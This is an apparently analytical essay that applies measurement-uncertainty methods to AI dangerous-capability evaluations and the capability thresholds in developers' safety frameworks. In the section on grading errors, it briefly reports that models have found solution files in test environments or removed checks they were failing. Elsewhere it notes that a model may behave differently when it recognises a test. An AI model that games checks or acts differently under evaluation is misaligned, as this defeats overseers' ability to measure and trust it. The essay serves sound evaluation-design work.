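Knowing the process also changes the odds for a single item. In another OIML example, a machine makes resistors with limits of 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. The resistors average 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the meter has a u of 0.04. A resistor that reads exactly 1,500.2 is about 70% likely to be good, compared with 50% based on the reading alone, because the machine makes more resistors just inside the limit than just outside it. OIML's formula gives the reading nine times the weight of the machine's average, so the best estimate is 1,500.18 ohms.

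An AI developer has much less evidence to use. It releases a few models a year, each meant to be more capable than the last, and it lacks a more accurate test to check them against. It can estimate the chance that a model exactly at the limit would pass, but an estimate of the average risk over future models would depend mostly on its assumptions about them.

### The good items that a guard band rejects

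The obvious objection to guard bands is that they waste good items. Of every 100 of OIML's resistors, 10 are bad. When the factory tests them with a guard band of 0.02 ohms, 84 pass, and only one of those is bad. But 7 of the 16 it rejects are good.

The waste is worse for the ball bearings. OIML calculates a producer's risk of 7.5% and describes this as 75 good bearings in every 1,000 rejected. By its own formula, however, the risk is 75 good bearings rejected in every 1,000 made. Only about 116 of those 1,000 are rejected, so roughly two thirds of the rejects are good.

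Approval rules have this problem too. Jiang and Yang calculate that, with a sample of 32 parts, the estimated index must be at least 1.62 to limit the risk of approving a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 to 5%. By their formula, a supplier would need a true index of about 2 to be 95% sure of passing, which puts the average part six standard deviations inside the limit instead of the four that correspond to 1.33. They present the higher threshold as a measure of how much risk the ordinary rule carries, and do not recommend that everyone adopt it.

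The guard band causes only part of the waste. Without it, the resistor factory would accept everything up to the limits, and by the same calculation would reject about 4 good resistors and accept 2 bad ones in every 100. With the guard band, it rejects 7 good ones and accepts 1 bad one. The guard band therefore stops one more bad resistor per 100, but also rejects about three more good ones.

One reply to the objection is to measure better. The guard band is a multiple of the uncertainty u, so halving u halves the band. A better instrument helps even without a guard band. In OIML's example, reducing u from an eighth to a fortieth of the tolerance band's width cuts false rejections from 1.5% to 0.07% of all items, and false acceptances from 0.1% to 0.04%.

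Sometimes the only remedy is better measurement. If the standard uncertainty u is a quarter of the width of the tolerance band, an inspector who wants to be 95% sure can accept only readings in the middle tenth of the band. But better measurement costs money, and repeating the same measurement doesn't always help. Averaging four readings halves the uncertainty if their errors are random, but it doesn't remove an error that all four share, such as one caused by a worn micrometer.

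The other reply is to accept the waste and ask whether it is worth the price. Suppose a false acceptance costs F and a false rejection costs R. If an item has a probability p of being good, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + R)

Simple acceptance, which passes anything at least 50% likely to be good, is right when a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad. Requiring a 95% probability is right when a false acceptance is 19 times as bad. Police who want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they write a ticket are treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

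Wrongly rejecting an item can also be worse than wrongly accepting it. UKAS describes a gold miner who sorts ore by density and keeps any sample with at least a 0.5% chance of being gold. Nearly all the samples near that cut-off are worthless, but the miner keeps them because throwing away gold is 199 times as bad for him as grading one more rock.

OIML leaves it to the business or the policymaker to judge how serious each kind of wrong decision is, and the usual 5% risk of false acceptance is only a convention. A developer that thinks releasing a model above its capability limit is a thousand times worse than holding back a harmless one should set the guard band at about 3.1 standard uncertainties (k = 3.1), nearly twice the usual 1.645.

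## Stating the capability limit and the score that stands for it

A guard band is a distance from a limit, so a developer needs a limit before it can use any of these formulas. A shaft needs only one number, the largest permitted diameter, because the drawing and the micrometer both use millimetres. A capability limit usually starts as a sentence about the world, such as "the model could break into a mid-sized company's network without expert help", while the test produces a score such as 66 out of 100. The score is a proxy, a quantity the developer can measure in place of one it can't. The developer therefore has to decide both what ability is unacceptable and what score represents it, and it can get either decision wrong.

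### The limits that developers have written

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets separate limits for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the limit for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

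A model reaches the limit for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Footnotes define most of the terms. The model's users might be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists it replaces number perhaps in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

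Anthropic's models can reach its limit for automated research and development (R&D) in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration.

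OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different capability limits. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the High level for biology at meaningful help for novices in making known threats. A model reached Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people. For AI research, Critical included producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the weapons limit at giving actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. One of its research limits was AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

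### Whether a limit names one measurable quantity

The methods in JCGM 106 need a scalar, or single number, with essentially one true value. None of these limits fully meets both conditions.

In the limit for known weapons, "significantly help" describes the difference between what a group achieves with the model and what it would achieve without it. That difference depends on the group, the weapon and the group's other tools, so one model has many true values. Help with chemistry and help with biology are also separate abilities with no common scale. A developer could define a single scale by specifying the group, the weapon and the other tools, for instance as the increase in the probability that five biology graduates with a year and $100,000 produce a particular toxin. That increase would have a true value, but nobody could safely measure it, and the developer would still have to choose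 how large an increase is "significant".

Google DeepMind's expected harm is in principle a single number, the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. But it depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well governments respond, neither of which is a property of the model.

Anthropic's footnotes on novel weapons fix the conditions for judging the capability, much as a note on a drawing fixes the temperature for measuring a shaft. The result is still yes or no, since the team either gets through all of design, validation, formulation and dissemination or doesn't. This resembles a fit more than a diameter. A full-length GO ring also checks thickness, straightness and roundness together, without combining them into a number. The lack of a scalar therefore weakens the comparison with a micrometer more than the comparison with a gauge. But nobody can build an equivalent gauge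 for this capability, because the only exact test would be to let a real team try.

The acceleration limit fails for different reasons. "Double" is a ratio and therefore a scalar, but its value depends on a baseline that is hard to determine, and it describes the pace of a company's progress rather than a model. Anthropic also has a limit for AI systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets. A model that already had the necessary skills could cross that limit without improving if its users gave it more access.

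The guard-band formulas still work on the test score, because it is one number, but they don't account for the gap between the score and the capability limit. Suppose the developer with the 100 practice machines accepts scores up to 62, which is 8 points below its threshold of 70. A new model scores 55 and passes. In a full simulation, it then breaks into a company's network by combining small flaws, a skill the practice machines didn't test because each has only one flaw. The score of 55 was accurate, but the developer was wrong to think that models become able to break into company networks only at 70. Measuring the score more precisely would not have revealed that mistake. A guard band with k = 3.1 holds the risk to 0.1% only for a claim about the score.

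### The rewording of the automated R&D limit

In March 2025 Anthropic split its limit for AI research into two levels, a lower one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capability. By February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), confidently ruling out the lower level required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month and reworded this limit in April and July.

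The February version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are far apart, as a calculation from Anthropic's own illustration in version 3.4 shows. If developers use three times as much computing power for training each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, "effective" computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate in one year.

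Researchers also need computers to try out their ideas, so tripling the pace takes more than three times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, progressing three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. By the same model, a company whose researchers became twice as productive would progress only about 1.2 times as fast overall. It would have crossed the limit if the limit refers to researcher productivity, but would be well short of it if the limit refers to overall progress.

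In April Anthropic clarified that the limit refers to the rate of progress, and in July it specified what to compare that rate with. Progress must now be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before such help. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate, AI has doubled the rate of progress. This does not count, because the observed pace is the same as before. Anthropic wants the limit to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace need not lead there. It conceded that the limit "has proven difficult to operationalize".

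Both rewordings chose the reading that is harder to reach. The reasons are sound, and Anthropic published them, so outsiders can judge them. But in metrology the parties agree on the rule before anyone measures, and Anthropic was still settling its rule as its models approached the limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had private data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the limit by mid-July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's public estimate was an acceleration of less than 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Both can be right, and neither the baseline nor the index of capability is precise enough to make the difference between 1.97 and 2 meaningful.

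METR later estimated about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the limit as worded. Four days later, as Zinner recounts, Anthropic told investors that it had met the limit, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A limit gauge can't check a shaft that nobody has made. The closest equivalent in machining is adjusting a worn tool before any shaft fails.

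### How much risk a limit permits

A designer who sets a shaft's upper limit at 25.000 mm starts from the hole it has to fit. Similarly, a developer setting a capability limit should start from how much harm it is willing to risk. Risk managers call this a risk tolerance and state it as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical developer might accept at most one chance in 10,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

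*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It records the quotations and reasoning behind each percentage score. The weighted overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues explain that the companies' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

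Copying competitors would not help much here. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would reach 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes tolerances.

The study compares a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents, and it scores what companies have written, not how good the commitments are or whether the companies keep them. It also came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Even so, version 3.4 attaches no probability to the limits described above. A rough figure would be better than an adjective, despite the objection that nobody has the data to calculate one and a made-up figure would look more exact than it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance makes it visible when a company weakens its standards, whereas a company can quietly change what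 it means by "severe". A developer also needs a figure to decide how wide to make the guard band.

### Tying a score to the limit

Anthropic does not fix the scores in advance. Since October 2024 it has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the limit, because tests chosen beforehand might miss new risks or be stricter than the limit. Its testers can use their best current methods, but outsiders have no number to hold the company to. Whether a developer fixes the score early or late, the few ways to connect it to the limit all have weaknesses.

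The threshold of 70 on the practice machines came from a human baseline, the average score of professional security testers. This figure is easy to understand, but it depends on whom the developer hired and how long they had. It also works best for tasks short enough to pay people to do. An early version of Anthropic's policy tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, whereas replacing a research staff means handling months-long projects. Evaluators also soon run out of longer and harder tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

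METR judged Mythos 5 to be a roughly on-trend advance, relying partly on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, also describes the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. The comparison takes little effort, and it starts from models whose behaviour in use is already known. But if successive models score 50, 58, 66 and 74, the last is on trend and still over a limit of 70. An on-trend result is even less reassuring for the acceleration limit, which is about how steep the trend is.

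A bottleneck test checks whether a model can help with one difficult step that every route to a weapon passes through. If it can't, the model is below the limit however good it is at everything else, so the test doesn't need a trend. A model that can help with that step isn't necessarily above the limit, because it may still fail at others. The test also depends on experts having picked the right step, which can change. Anthropic's limit for novel weapons describes scarce expertise as "currently" the main barrier. If laboratories began to sell that expertise as a service, a model could fail the test and still make an attack much easier.

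All of these methods require expert judgement, since someone has to choose the humans, the earlier model or the bottleneck. Sometimes the assessment depends mostly on it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but was uncertain.

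Experts can disagree about the same evidence, and outsiders often can't check who is right. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. Much of the confidential evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A developer can make expert judgement easier to check by having the experts write down, before the test, which score would change their minds.

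If the methods suggest different scores, the developer should use the lowest. Suppose professionals average 70 on the practice machines, but experts who have studied real break-ins would start to worry at 60. The developer should therefore set the threshold at 60. This may hold back a harmless model, but a threshold of 70 would be unsafe if the experts are right.

### Averages, single steps and whole attacks

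A developer that tests several abilities must also decide whether to combine the scores. Under Taylor's principle, that depends on whether one fault alone makes the part bad.

High capability in one dangerous domain is usually enough to make a model dangerous. A model as good as a leading virologist is dangerous even if weak scores in chemistry and cyberattacks pull its average below the limit. An average makes more sense for automated R&D, because Anthropic words its acceleration limit in terms of aggregate capabilities, but it can still mislead. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of doubled progress covered "well specified tasks". A model may improve quickly at those while remaining poor at choosing what to research.

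Separate limits give a harmless model more chances to fail. If it takes tests in four domains, and measurement error gives it a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in each, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴, if the errors are independent). The developer can reduce this chance by repeating any test that the model fails narrowly, but must write that into the decision rule beforehand.

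Scores on the separate steps of a single attack are harder to interpret. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested on it separately. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the attacker can see when a step has failed and retry it once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack 82%. The model might instead lose track of a long task and do worse than 33%. Because the same five scores fit all of these outcomes, testers can distinguish them only by testing the whole attack.

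The wording of the limit determines which test the developer needs. Anthropic's limit for novel weapons concerns the "end-to-end" work of designing and deploying an agent, so it calls for a test of the whole process. Its limit for known weapons concerns help, and help with one hard step could be enough, so a model that fails the whole process may still be over that limit. Where a full simulation is too expensive or too dangerous, tests of single steps can clear a model that fails at a step the attack requires, but not one that does fairly well at every step.

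## Estimating the uncertainty of a capability score

A guard band is a multiple of the standard uncertainty u, so the developer with a score of 66 on its 100 practice machines needs a value for u. Earlier examples assumed that the score could easily be off by 8 points. A calibration laboratory would calculate the figure from an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of error in a measurement and its standard uncertainty.

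A budget for the micrometer might have 0.6 micrometres for the calibration of the instrument, 0.3 for temperature, and 0.7 for the way readings vary when the inspector repeats them. Independent errors partly cancel, so the laboratory adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.0 micrometre

The largest entries account for most of the total uncertainty. Removing the temperature error would only reduce the total from 0.97 to 0.92, so the laboratory should work on the larger errors instead.

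Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, apply this discipline to software that locates a person in a mine from a phone's readings of the Earth's magnetic field. Their argument, which doesn't depend on this application, is that the performance of an AI system is a measured quantity, so anyone who reports it should define it and state its uncertainty.

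An uncertainty budget for a dangerous-capability test needs to cover at least six sources of uncertainty: the limited number of tasks, correlated results on related tasks, variation between runs, grading errors, incomplete elicitation, and differences between the test and real use.

### The number of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of an underlying skill, and its standard error is

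√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. The formula comes from elementary statistics, but Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that the literature on language model tests had largely ignored such methods. A model that passes 50% of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. With 400 tasks the error is 2.5 points.

A score of 66% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% interval of 57% to 75%, so the threshold of 70% is well inside the interval. The supposed 8 points were too few to cover sampling error alone.

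Many dangerous-capability tests are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) suite of short hacking exercises had 71 tasks when McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be 5.9 points for those 71 tasks and 8.1 points for the 38 software tasks on which METR ran Claude Mythos 5.

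The formula also breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of ten tasks, the formula gives an error of zero, yet a model that could solve 26% of such tasks would fail all ten about one time in twenty. At the high end, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, so the institute could put only a very loose upper limit on their ability.

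Testers also have to say whether a score describes the model's performance on the exact questions in the test or on the wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because the test questions might happen to be easier or harder than the wider set. A capability limit concerns generalized accuracy, since real attackers will target machines other than the 100 practice machines.

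NIST also tried a method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's skill. It often gave narrower intervals on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

Miller recommends comparing two models task by task, which is more precise than comparing their overall scores because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. Suppose an older model scored 58 on the practice machines and the new one scores 66. If the developer treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference is 6.8. If the developer compares the models task by task and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.8. This requires no extra testing, but 8 points is still less than two standard errors, so the new model may not be better.

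### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the practice machines contain 20 kinds of flaw, with five machines for each. A model that has learned to exploit one kind will probably break into all five machines that have it, so the fifth machine adds little information.

With groups of equal size m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

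√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the standard error on the score of 66 rises by a factor of √2, from 4.7 to 6.7 points. If the five machines in a group always all succeeded or all failed, the test would in effect have only 20 tasks, and the standard error would be 10.6 points.

Miller measured this effect on real tests using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. No single correction fits all three tests, so testers have to calculate the effect from their own results.

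The steps of a long attack are an extreme case of dependent tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that gets stuck early may never reach the later steps. A developer who treated the steps as 32 independent tasks would report a standard error of about 9 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%, even though it had tested the model on only one network and learned little about its performance on others.

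### Variation between runs

A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score, the square of its standard error, into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task)/n

Running each task K times divides the variance within tasks by K but doesn't change the variance between tasks. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Four runs of each task reduce it to 3.5, but no number of runs can reduce it below 2.9.

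When each task has been run only once, the formula for the pass rate already covers both task sampling and run-to-run variation, so adding run-to-run variation to the budget counts it twice. Treating repeated runs as new tasks has the opposite effect and understates the error. Five runs of 100 tasks give 500 results, and using n = 500 in the formula gives an error of 2.2 points, which is below the floor of 2.9 points from task sampling. The correct error is 3.4 points.

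The better way to reduce uncertainty, adding questions or adding runs, depends on the test. NIST compared two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent each time they met a given question, but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, their results varied more between attempts at the same question and less from one question to another. Adding questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the table test, and adding runs would reduce it more on the logic test.

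Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this can turn variation within tasks, which repetition reduces, into variation between tasks, which repetition doesn't reduce. In one of his examples, the variance between tasks triples. Even at temperature zero, the way a provider batches requests can change the output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance builds on a draft that the US agency announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

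An average over runs can also hide the most dangerous ones. Platte and colleagues trained the same system many times and found one configuration whose average easily passed a test, although its worst 5% of runs did far worse than guessing. They therefore base their decision on the 5th percentile. A navigation aid is most dangerous on its weakest runs, but a model with a dangerous capability is most dangerous on its strongest. If a model breaks into a machine on 20% of runs, an attacker who can try five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The developer should decide before the test whether its threshold applies to the success rate per run or over five tries.

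### Grading errors

A script that checks for a secret code makes few mistakes. An answer about how to grow a virus contains no such code, so developers often use another language model to grade it, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose the judge fails 10% of good answers and passes 5% of bad ones. A model that gives good answers 66% of the time scores 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.05 = 0.61, or 61 points. A model that gives good answers 20% of the time scores 22. Grading errors raise low scores and lower high ones, which makes the most capable models look safer than they are.

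The International Network recommends checking the judge against human graders on a representative sample. In this example, if experts regraded 200 random answers, the testers could estimate the 5-point correction with a standard error of about 2 points. The guidance gives no typical size for grading error, and a single figure would be of little use because the error depends on the judge, the subject and the clarity of the marking scheme. On difficult biology questions, the experts may also disagree, in which case more regrading would not establish the right mark.

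Scripts can give scores that are too high. Models have found solution files that testers left in the test environment, or removed a check they were failing, and testers usually discover this only by reading the records of the run.

### Weak elicitation

Errors from sampling tasks and runs are random, so they shrink as the testers add tasks. A systematic error, like that of a worn micrometer, shifts every result in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. If the testers stop the model before it has finished its work, using 10,000 practice machines will bring the standard error down to about half a point, but the score will be just as wrong.

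Weak elicitation is this kind of error. It nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, because a bad prompt can hide an ability the model has, while even a good prompt can't add one it lacks. OpenAI's framework, in a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, therefore treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) puts danger on a single scale and assumes that tests never detect a level above an AI model's true level, y. It uses the highest level detected, ŷ, as the estimate of y, so the average error, E[ŷ] − y, is never positive. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, with a detection rate of r per point, the estimate is too low by about 1/r on average. At a rate of 0.2 per point, the average shortfall is about 5 points.

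McFadyen and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They used five public benchmarks to test six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the limit on tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and they let the model summarize its earlier work when it ran out of room and submit up to 999 answers. Each model had ten runs at every task, and in five of those runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct.

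| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

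The gains of nearly 12 points are rough estimates. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and the gain on both benchmarks varied by 10 points or more either way. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether it was right and 8.3 when it wasn't. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the attempt either works or doesn't, but someone asking about chemistry may not. Even when the model got no feedback, the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, and a real user might not know which answer to pick.

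The gains on software are small partly because the starting token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An elicitation error is always the difference in score between one way of running a test and a better one, so a developer can't look it up for a benchmark as it could a property of steel.

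Hacking tests are closer to the decision a developer has to make. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. An average run at the highest limit cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

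More tokens are only one form of elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than switching model versions did. AISI warns that current methods are inconsistent and often don't carry over from one model or task to another. Newer models also gain more from a larger token limit, so a correction measured on last year's model will probably be too small for this year's. For the same reason, the error doesn't cancel when a developer compares a new model with an old one at the same low limit.

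Testers can at least see whether a score has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full token limit with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full limit − score at half limit)/log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the trend continued. They call growth weak if g is below 1. On AISI's hacking suite, g was still above 1 at 50 million tokens for all ten models they looked at. If the developer's model scores 64 on the practice machines at half the token limit and 66 at the full limit, g is 2/0.30, or nearly 7 points. An attacker who used ten times the full limit might therefore reach 73, which is over the threshold.

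Elicitation can occasionally overstate ability, when testers keep adjusting their prompts to fit the particular tasks. The International Network's remedy is to tune the prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another, typically 20–30% of the total. This is sound practice, but with 100 practice machines it leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score. With 25 machines, the standard error on a score of 66 would be 9.5 points, compared with 4.7 for all 100. To avoid this bias, a developer with a small test has to accept more random error or write more tasks.

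A symmetric interval misrepresents an error that is mostly in one direction. With the allowance for related tasks, the score of 66 has a 95% interval of 53 to 79, which implies that 53 and 79 are equally plausible. But if elicitation was weak, the true value is much more likely to be near 79 than near 53. Metrologists first correct a reading for any known systematic error, then add the correction's uncertainty to the budget.

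Suppose the testers start from the 7 points that a larger token limit might add, allow another 9 for better prompts and tools, and judge that full elicitation would add between 0 and 16 points, with every value equally likely. The correction is the middle of that range, 8 points, and its standard uncertainty is the width of the range divided by √12, or 4.6 points. The correction raises the best estimate of the model's ability from 66 to 74, which takes it above the threshold.

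### From the test to real use

The practice machines have no security staff watching them, which makes them easier to attack than a real network. On the other hand, a real attacker can help the model when it gets stuck, which the test doesn't allow. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently. These errors can make the score too high or too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

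Part of the problem is that most tests measure the model alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that what matters is uplift, which is how much more harm a person could cause with the model's help than with conventional tools, and that evaluations rarely measure it.

The threshold adds its own error. A human baseline is useful only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. NIST found that the difficulty ratings question writers gave a set of graduate-level science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models. If the same is true of the practice machines, a model could match the professionals' score of 70 by solving a very different set of 70 machines, and its score would be poor evidence that it could do their job.

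A larger test of the same kind would not reduce any of this uncertainty. The developer could run full simulations on a few models and check how well their practice-machine scores predicted the results, but a few models would support only a rough guess. The newest guidance, from the International Network, doesn't help much either. It leaves out uplift studies, expert assessments and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of what is specific to agents, the systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

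### Adding up the budget

The table below is an uncertainty budget for the score of 66. It assumes one run per machine and divides the basic error of 4.7 points between tasks and runs in the same proportion as in Miller's example.

| Source of error | Correction to the score | Standard uncertainty (points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited number of tasks | None | 2.7 | Calculation |
| Related tasks | None | 4.7 | Calculation from results for each kind of flaw |
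| Variation between runs | None | 3.9 | Calculation, after repeating some runs |
| Grading by script | About 0 | About 0 | Checks on a sample |
| Incomplete elicitation | +8 | 4.6 | Some measurement, mostly judgement |
| Gap between test and real use | Unknown | No figure | Judgement |

Adding the squares of the component uncertainties and taking the square root gives a combined standard uncertainty of 8.1 points, which still excludes the gap between the evaluation and real use. The corrected estimate is 74, with a 95% range of 58 to 90. Under guarded acceptance with a 5% risk, the developer could release the model without added safeguards only if it scored below 50.

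A developer could fairly call the elicitation figures guesses. Calibration laboratories also put judgements in their budgets, such as how far a room's temperature might drift, but they write down the number and the reason for it. Leaving an entry blank has the same effect as entering zero, which the results on hacking tasks make the least believable value. The gap between the test and real use is harder to estimate. If the testers can't defend any number for it, they should leave it out of the sum and say so, because the 8.1 then describes the score and not the danger.

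### How system cards report uncertainty

Developers publish their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. They usually use words to describe the uncertainty in their main conclusions about dangerous capabilities.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its limit for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The warning is candid, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic put the chance that the model was over the limit at 5% or 45%, which would call for different decisions.

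Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the limit for automated AI research. It described the model as comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability, though not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. With a comparison like this, the uncertainty of the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. If testers underestimated Mythos 5, they could have underestimated Opus 5 by as much without noticing.

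In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. That statement concerns the upper end of a range, which is the right end to worry about. But OpenAI gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence would have to be for the company to rule the capability out.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* observes that when developers draw error bars, the bars almost always show one standard error each way. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95% interval will think the test is about twice as precise as it is. For the score of 66, the bar would run from 61 to 71, while the 95% interval would run from 57 to 75. The article also notes that only 16% of 445 research papers on benchmarks used any statistical test.

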